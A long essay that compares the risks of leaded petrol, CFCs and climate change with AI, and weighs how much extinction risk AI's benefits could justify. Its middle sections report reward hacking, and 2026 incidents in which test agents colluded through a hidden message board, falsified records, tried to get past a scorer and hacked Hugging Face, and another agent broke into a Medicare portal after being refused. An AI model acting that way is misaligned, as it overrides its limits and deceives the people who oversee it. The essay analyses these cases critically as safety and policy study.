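*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 each. The estimate used blood samples that national surveys had taken from 11,616 small children since 1976. For the years from 1940 until those surveys began, the paper estimated children's blood lead from sales of leaded petrol, because the two had risen and fallen closely together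 between 1976 and 1993.

They then sorted the children of each year into seven bands by the level of lead in their blood. An earlier study of pooled data from several countries had estimated how many IQ points a child loses at each level. McFarland and colleagues multiplied each band's estimated loss by the number of people in it and added up the results. People born between 1966 and 1970 had the largest estimated loss, an average of 5.9 points.

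The total covers lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, although petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the 1980s. It also depends on estimated blood levels for everyone born before the surveys, including the generation that lost most. Most people would never notice a loss of two or three points. The same researchers later estimated the effect on mental health, and Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) quotes one of them, Aaron Reuben, comparing it for most people to "a low-grade fever". Harm of this kind is hard to notice in any one person, so the Ethyl partners could truthfully say that motorists were not falling ill at the pump.

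### A gas with no apparent faults

Refrigerators of the 1920s commonly ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all toxic gases that could kill if they leaked in a closed kitchen. GM owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire and wanted a gas that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley's team soon made dichlorodifluoromethane, the first of the CFCs that the company sold as Freon. *Thomas Midgley, Jr. may have been the most environmentally disastrous person* describes how Midgley presented it to the American Chemical Society by breathing in a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. He had used similar showmanship when he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead, but this time the demonstration was honest.

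Midgley was not at fault for the harm from CFCs, because he had no way to detect it. Physicists had detected ozone high in the atmosphere before the First World War, and by the early 1930s they were working out how sunlight forms it, so Phillips goes a little too far in writing that hardly anyone then knew what the ozone layer was. But nobody had linked ozone to chlorine, and no instrument could have found traces of CFCs in the open air. The British scientist James Lovelock built one sensitive enough in the 1950s. He used such a detector to find CFCs over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and even then he thought they were harmless.

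In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, asked what eventually happened to the CFCs released into the air. CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe in a kitchen but also means that neither rain nor ordinary sunlight removes them from the lower air. They drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and free their chlorine.

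An ozone molecule consists of three oxygen atoms. A free chlorine atom takes one of them, leaving ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then combines with the one the chlorine took, which makes more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Molina and Rowland predicted that the ozone layer would thin and let through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

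They had worked this out from laboratory chemistry, before anyone had seen the damage. In 1985 three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The chemists had expected gradual thinning, not a deep hole that opened over Antarctica every spring. They were right about the cause, but had not foreseen that reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere release chlorine much faster. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol.

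Until 1974 the makers did not know of a plausible way in which their product did harm. Those who kept selling it after that knew of the risk and discounted it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this as the usual course when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm. Honest experts disagree about it at first, people with money at stake join the dispute, and outsiders struggle to tell the two groups apart.

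### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide falls between the two cases. Scientists have known for more than a century that it traps heat. But no one who opened a coal mine in 1800 could have known, and by the time anyone calculated how much warming to expect, most of the world's economy ran on fossil fuels.

The oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, did some of those calculations itself. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes assessed their accuracy in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. In 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists, they found 16 temperature projections dated between 1977 and 2003. Most came from models the scientists had built or run themselves, usually with outside researchers. Supran and colleagues converted the graphs into numbers and compared them with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if the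 difference could be due to statistical uncertainty.

A forecaster can also be right by luck, if he overestimates future emissions and underestimates their effect. The study therefore also compared projected and observed warming for a given amount of added heat. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent models of the period. Company scientists also correctly predicted that the warming would first become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. Meanwhile, the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science and disparaged climate models.

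Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their work, which anyone can do because the memos and temperature records are public. Their result also suggests that secrecy didn't keep the world from acting. Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists did, and it published some of these projections in journals, so governments could have acted on the same knowledge without seeing Exxon's memos. But the company also spread doubt, which gave people a reason to wait.

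### Three cents and ten cents

Pollution is the standard example of an externality. Suppose a company earns 3 cents on a gallon of leaded petrol, the profit Midgley expected, and the lead does 10 cents of damage to other people's health (a figure invented for this example). The sale leaves the world 7 cents worse off, but the company still sells the petrol because it collects the 3 cents and pays none of the 10. It would also choose lead over an alcohol blend that earned it 1 cent and harmed nobody.

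A government can correct this by charging the company 10 cents a gallon, or by forbidding any sale that does more harm than good. But governments usually discount harm that comes later, which means reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate of 7%, 10 cents of damage that comes in 30 years counts as only 1.3 cents (10 divided by 1.07 thirty times). That is less than 3 cents, so the government allows the sale even though it started from the full 10 cents of harm.

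The method makes sense in that someone who invests 1.3 cents at 7% today will have 10 cents in 30 years, enough to pay for the damage. But this works only if somebody invests the money and gives it to the people harmed, and nobody set up such a fund for the children of the 1960s. The money must also make up for the loss, which is doubtful when a child has lost some intelligence.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2% a year the same harm counts as 5.5 cents and the sale fails. The result changes at just over 4%, well within the range that economists argue about. An official who wants to approve a product can therefore do so without denying any of the medical evidence, by choosing a high rate. The Ethyl partners didn't need this calculation, because nobody was asking them to pay. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health care savings from removing lead would be worth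 more than ten times the cost.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a general problem with controlling technology, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new and society can still control it, people do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

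In 1930, for example, when CFCs were new, GM could have dropped them at almost no cost, but had no reason to. By 1974 there was a reason, but factories, jobs and millions of refrigerators depended on them. The experts of 1926 were in much the same position with leaded petrol, since they could not study widespread use before it happened. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had refused to study the additive for GM because the company would not give him enough freedom, had foreseen the result. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech of April 1925, in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

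But Henderson's speech also fits the dilemma poorly, because he did know enough. Although the exact dose was uncertain, a ban in 1925 would have been cheap and well justified. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the dilemma is often milder than Collingridge thought, because a new product can do harm in an old way. Doctors already knew what lead does to the body when tetraethyl lead was introduced, so they didn't need fifty years of traffic to find out. The hardest cases are those, like CFCs, in which nobody yet knows how the product causes harm.

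Collingridge suggested ways to soften the dilemma, mostly by making mistakes easier to correct. He thought society should keep several options open, avoid depending on any one technology, and prefer many small units to a few large, expensive ones. Drivers in the 1920s had more options than petrol sellers admitted, and could already buy benzene blends at the pump. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead, and by the 1960s so few people remembered the alternatives that Kehoe could tell a Senate committee that perhaps none existed.

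### What the products were worth

These products were very useful. Tetraethyl lead prevented knock, so engineers could build engines that got more power out of each gallon. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, historians of public health and severe critics of the lead industry, wrote that it allowed the car to develop essentially as we know it. CFCs let ordinary families keep food and medicine cold without a poisonous gas in the kitchen. The New York Times argued in November 1924 that nobody stops making explosives or aeroplanes because they are dangerous, and its editors had a point, since a society that rejected everything with a serious risk would have neither.

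However, a product's benefit is only its improvement over the best alternative. In 1930 the alternatives to CFCs were sulphur dioxide and ammonia, so the benefit was large, and Midgley was right to develop CFCs given what anyone knew then. The benefit of leaded petrol was much smaller, because petrol could be blended with alcohol or benzene instead.

How much smaller is open to dispute. Alcohol matched lead when it made up 10% to 20% of the fuel. GM's competitor Ford reported that distillers could make it for 10 to 20 cents a gallon, so a gallon of the blend would have contained 1 to 4 cents' worth, which would have replaced some of the petrol. The lead in a gallon cost about a penny. On price alone, lead saved drivers perhaps a cent or two a gallon. Supply was a bigger obstacle. Midgley's forecast implies a market of about six billion gallons a year, so a 10% blend for everyone would have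 needed 600 million gallons of alcohol. Refiners could not have produced that right away, and they would probably have needed several of the alternatives at once. This is an argument for using lead for a few years while industry built something better, as GM first intended, but not for using it for another half century.

### Which case AI resembles

AI is closer to leaded petrol than to CFCs in how much people knew about the danger beforehand. Nobody warned Midgley that chlorine from CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but frontier AI developers named loss of human control as a danger before building the systems they fear most.

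OpenAI and Anthropic publish their warnings, whereas GM received its warnings in private letters and assured the public that leaded petrol was safe. The danger from AI is also less certain. Doctors had seen lead poisoning for centuries and argued only about the dose, but no one has seen a superintelligence, and researchers still disagree about whether one would escape control. In that respect the AI warnings are more like Exxon's climate projections, in which an industry's own experts described a harm that had yet to arrive. But Exxon's scientists could calculate from well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable theory, so a particular failure could still surprise them, as the ozone hole surprised the chemists.

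Once a warning is published, makers can no longer claim ignorance, but they still earn the same from each sale. Even after Henderson's speech appeared in The New York Times and the deaths at Bayway made front pages around the world, American refiners put lead in nearly all their petrol. Sharing the danger does not always stop makers either. Midgley had lead poisoning himself and went on promoting leaded petrol.

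Delay, however, explains much less about AI than about pollution. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a 10-cent harm five years away still counts as 7.1 cents, which is more than the 3-cent gain from the sale. Several leading AI developers warn of serious danger within a few years. If they keep building, it cannot be because the harm is too distant to count. They must think the harm is unlikely, expect far larger benefits than in the pollution example, or believe that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

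## When an AI system does what nobody asked

AI developers have less direct control over their product than the companies that made leaded petrol, which knew its formula, or the scientists at Los Alamos, who chose the parts of the bomb and how they fitted together. AI developers write the program that trains a model, but not the model's behaviour. The model tries things, the program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, the model may learn to earn it in a way nobody intended. This can happen even if the developers mean well and no customer misuses the product, which adds a gap between intent and consequence that petrol and bombs do not have.

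### From a goal to a score

OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 gives a simple example. Developers want models that write software well, but nobody can judge millions of programs by hand, so they set tasks that a computer can mark. In this task, an agent (a copy of a model that can use a computer and work through many steps by itself) had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the original and check whether its version gave the same results.

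The agent found a fault in the set-up that gave it access to the original program, and it submitted an exact copy. The copy earned the reward, so training made the model more likely to do the same kind of thing again. The training was meant to improve the model's skill at writing software, but the score measured whether the two programs matched, and the model could achieve that by copying.

Training can quickly make rare cheating common. Suppose that honest attempts at a task succeed one time in ten, that copying always succeeds, and that the model copies in 1% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts it produces 99 honest successes and 10 copied ones, so copies make up 9% of the successes. If the next version behaves like the successful attempts, it will copy 9% of the time, the version after that 50%, and the one after that 91%. These figures are invented, and real training moves in smaller steps,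 but in the same direction. When a task has no honest solution, cheating accounts for all of the successes.

Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models, and that the company has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has found. Preventing it is hard partly because shortcuts are often welcome. A programmer who reuses existing code saves her employer money, but a student who does so in an exam fails, and the model has to learn which situation it is in.

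### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, partly to decide what safeguards they needed. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a collection called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as failure. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

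The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They worked for METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, though Greenblatt came from another, Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave messages for one another on the system through which OpenAI supplied them with software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

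Many of these agents had tasks they could not do. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a second check would review the record of their work and disqualify cheats, so they held off submitting the flags. (Words like "believed" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning and imply nothing about consciousness.) According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected. Some ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments for the others.

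The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold clues about how the scoring worked. On 11 July more than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the message board joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

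The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. The second explanation fits better because the agents already had the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

Still, Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

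### A government website in Australia

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and texts the government released to parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data.

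OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It is less clear whether the agent saw any login credentials. In its first email to the Australians, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of this, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* later reported that the agent had viewed some.

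OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

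That admission matters more than the late email. Clair Patterson could measure lead in ice and seawater without the Ethyl Corporation's permission, but the record of what this agent had done belonged to OpenAI. The public depended on the company responsible for the breach to find and report it. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the breach, in a review it began only after the attack on Hugging Face, and another month to tell anyone. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have been warned three weeks before the larger incident.

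The month's delay was avoidable. By October OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during training, and it reported another breach to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But companies could still decide what to disclose. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* describes another case that OpenAI discussed publicly only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require AI companies to report it immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

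### Bad containment or bad alignment?

One can also see these incidents as ordinary security failures. On this view, OpenAI gave powerful hacking tools impossible tasks, switched off the safeguards, left a way out and ignored the alarms. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, stresses the gaps in monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

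OpenAI's own report supports much of this. An alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were using the software supply system as a message board, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of that system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing two days later. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

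Some cases are configuration mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test by an outside firm, Irregular, which had accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the website, mistaking it for its assigned target. Disconnecting the test from the internet would have fully prevented the attack.

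Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. A failure of containment explains how the agents were able to attack, but not why they did.

The best evidence about why the agents behaved this way comes from their training. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible and found that the model cheated more as training went on. It also tried more often to get into systems it was not supposed to touch, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no proper way to set it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. Rewards for such behaviour can explain why it became more common during training, while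 weak containment by itself can't.

However, this evidence comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the training. The company's account of the cause is plausible, but outsiders have not checked it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

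The Medicare case also points to an alignment problem, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It was looking for a statistic, and when it was refused, it found a way around the refusal.

The models became over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, which favours the security explanation. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means that the models' restraint depended heavily on that setup, and developers want a model that stays within its limits without it.

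OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That seems right, because better containment would have protected Hugging Face but would not have stopped the agents from trying to get out.

### Harm without malice

Neither explanation requires anyone at OpenAI to have wished for harm. The company was measuring a danger in order to guard against it, and the impossible tasks were an accident. OpenAI says the managers responsible for security incidents had not understood the significance of the message board when testing resumed. If so, their mistake was closer to negligence than to recklessness, in the Model Penal Code's terms.

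The agents need not have been hostile either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune (2026), which quoted him, also reported that the AI did not know it was hacking, but METR later found that the agents knew they were breaking rules. Agents can knowingly break rules without hostility, just as a student can cheat in an exam while liking the teacher. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents that wanted to falsify their records meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack and called it malicious, according to the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

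A model can fail this way if it has a strong tendency to finish its task and a weak one to respect limits, and training can strengthen the first faster than the second. Such a model need not be hostile, so discarding hostile models would not prevent these failures. Customers also pay for persistence, so developers have a good reason to keep rewarding it.

A badly chosen score can now do more damage than it used to. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. The only consequence was an unfinished race. The agents of 2026 had the same kind of fault, but they could also find unknown flaws in software, work for days and divide the labour among hundreds of copies. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had achieved some results that no single agent of similar ability could have. OpenAI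 found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

Greater ability can also make the fault harder to find. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that the agents had successfully falsified. These were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones they had missed. Developers correct a model by looking at the record of what it did and changing what they reward. If a model can falsify that record well enough, they will reward the falsification too, just as they rewarded the agent that copied the hidden program.

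## Accepting a chance of extinction for a large benefit

Within about two days, Hugging Face had shut out the agents that attacked it. People who fear extinction from AI are worried about later systems that nobody could shut out, yet some of these people build AI anyway. They may be consistent, because a person can in principle accept a chance of everyone's death for a large enough benefit, just as anyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a tiny chance of death for a meal. How large a chance a person could accept depends on what the benefit is and what would happen without it.

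### Whether the air would burn

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb had to consider whether the first one would destroy the world. In 1942 about eight of them were working at Berkeley, California, when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the planet.

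Hans Bethe recalled the episode in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer called the reaction a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Oppenheimer accepted this when he returned, and the physicist Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

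Fusion spreads through air only if each new region gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nuclei heat the air, but the electrons in hot air give off radiation, which passes through the surrounding air and escapes. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the gains and losses in an August 1946 Los Alamos report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed the worst case, that every collision causes a reaction. Even under that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

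The margin of safety narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced them. In a fireball that big, the radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons as it escaped. The three physicists still wanted further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe said the matter had been settled before the first test in July 1945. But when James Conant, a senior science adviser, watched that test, the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

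In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a different account, based on a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure came out slightly lower. When another scientist repeated this in the 1970s, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. There had never been a probability of three in a million, he wrote, because igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible. He thought Compton had gone on worrying because he never saw the calculations. (Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

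Bethe is the better witness on the physics, but Compton may still have had a limit in mind before he knew the answer. A limit of three in a million would make sense, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. That chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, and a longer war could easily have killed more. But Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind, which suggests that he did not consider any level of risk acceptable.

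### How much risk wealth can justify

Bethe and Konopinski concluded that there was no risk of igniting the atmosphere, so they did not have to decide how much risk to accept. The Stanford economist Charles Jones took up that harder question for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He begins with the value of staying alive. American estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

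In a simplified case, life at present consumption is worth 6 and death is worth 0, and AI will either kill everyone or multiply consumption 55-fold. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.7. A 55-fold increase is nearly six doublings, so it adds 4 and makes life worth 10. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival multiplied by 10 equals the present value of 6, which means a 60% chance of survival and a 40% risk of extinction.

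Now suppose that each doubling of consumption adds only half as much to the value of life as the one before. Economists call this a risk aversion of 2, whereas logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1. Life is then worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. At 55 times today's consumption, life is worth about 6.98, and the break-even risk falls to 1 − 6/6.98, or about 14%. Further growth would barely raise that risk, because even infinite consumption would only make life worth 7.

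In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. At the start, a life is worth six years' consumption, so running the AI for another year means an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and they stop when the expected loss reaches 10%. With logarithmic utility, they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, so they should switch the AI off at once.

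His second model is more realistic because people also get 2% richer each year without AI. In this model, the AI either kills everyone as soon as it starts or never does. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth a year | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
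| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With logarithmic utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and many economists prefer a risk-aversion coefficient above 1. If they are right, wealth alone can justify a risk of only a few per cent.

### Longer lives and later generations

The acceptable risk in Jones's model rises sharply if AI also improves medicine. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and with a risk aversion of 2 it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. In the simplified case, an AI that doubled people's lifespans without making them richer would turn 6 into 12, for a break-even risk of 50%. The prospect of cures justifies more risk than the prospect of wealth because Jones counts an extra year of life as worth about as much as the years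 before it, while extra wealth is worth less to people the more they already have.

Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk if they would have become rich anyway. At 2% growth a year, consumption rises 55-fold in about 200 years without AI. Suppose AI could provide this wealth immediately, and humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size. With a risk aversion of 2, AI adds at most 0.98 units of utility to each of the first 200 years, or 196 in all. Extinction would eliminate 10,000 years worth up to 6.98 units each, or about 69,800. The break-even risk is therefore at most 196/69,800, or about 0.3%.

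Jones found the same effect, with a large exception. In his model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. This result depends on assuming that nobody would ever find another way to lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine could do it within a few centuries, AI would only bring longer lives sooner, as with the wealth in the example.

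### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for accepting a high risk of extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI often do. Refusing to play roulette is safe, but without superintelligence about 170,000 people will go on dying every day from ageing, disease and other causes.

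In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

In the model, only people now alive count, the thousandth year of a person's life is worth as much as the coming year, and the only choices are to launch now or never. Bostrom later relaxes the second and third assumptions but leaves future generations for other work. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

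Bostrom's 97% figure is also based on an average, which doesn't show how the years of life are distributed. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 years, average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 42. One critic accused Bostrom of listing justifications for people who would accept such a deal. He replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, and does not make the risk acceptable.

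Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where another reader predicted that people would quote it as an argument for building superintelligence quickly, even though its calculation left out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Some readers welcomed the paper because they thought its critics gave too little weight to the billions of people alive now.

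The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people, because they have less time to wait. But Haggstrom, at 58, was worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

### Other people's lives

Unlike a patient deciding about her own surgery, the leaders of a few companies are making a decision about AI that could kill everybody else. They may reasonably accept a risk that would be unreasonable for humanity as a whole. In the examples above, a person with a risk aversion of 2 who considers only the living breaks even at about a 14% chance of extinction, while one who also considers the next 10,000 years breaks even at 0.3%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that a risk of a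 few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

In Jones's model, richer people have less to gain from growth and more to lose by dying, so wealth ought to make the leaders of AI companies more cautious than most people. But the model leaves out other rewards. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain an unusual share of the profits and glory.

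The comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would double the patient's life expectancy. By that standard, nobody may launch a dangerous superintelligence without the consent of the people it might kill.

Requiring everyone's consent is too strict a standard for a shared risk, because someone would refuse any policy. A dying man whom superintelligence might cure could veto a pause in its development, and his granddaughter could veto a launch that might kill her. Killing her would be different from failing to save him, because the developers did not cause his disease, but a government that forbids a cure still has some part in his death.

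Societies usually decide whether to take shared risks without asking each person. A government may approve a dam even though some people downstream object. If the dam bursts, survivors can sue for compensation and vote the government out. These remedies make it more acceptable to proceed without everyone's consent, but extinction would leave nobody to use them. That makes it more important for the public to decide beforehand, through institutions that represent more people than the developers' customers and shareholders. Someone would also have to represent future generations, who could not take part.

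The physicists of 1942 could not consult the public about the risk of igniting the atmosphere without revealing the bomb project. After the war, Bethe (1946) explained the problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and called people's concern "very well taken". AI developers have less excuse for not consulting the public, because the public already knows what they are building.

### Probabilities nobody has measured

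The break-even risk is of little use without an estimate of the actual risk. Jones describes the 1% and 2% risks in his first model as "completely made up". Under logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the advice from 40 years of growth to an immediate stop. Surveys of researchers and forecasters do not provide a reliable estimate, because they collect opinions, which differ widely.

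The wartime physicists had a better method. They knew how nuclei and radiation behave. When they didn't know a number, they assumed the most dangerous value they could justify. No one can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

Even good physicists make mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. If one safety calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, a calculated risk of one in a billion can't be trusted.

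The benefits of AI are uncertain too. A 10% risk of extinction is lower than what Evan Hubinger of Anthropic expects within a decade. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, that risk is not worth taking if AI brings only 10% growth, but it is if AI also halves the death rate. Two people who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about building AI because one of them expects better medicine. No AI has yet come close to halving the death rate, so the estimate of this benefit is also a guess.

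### Now, later or never

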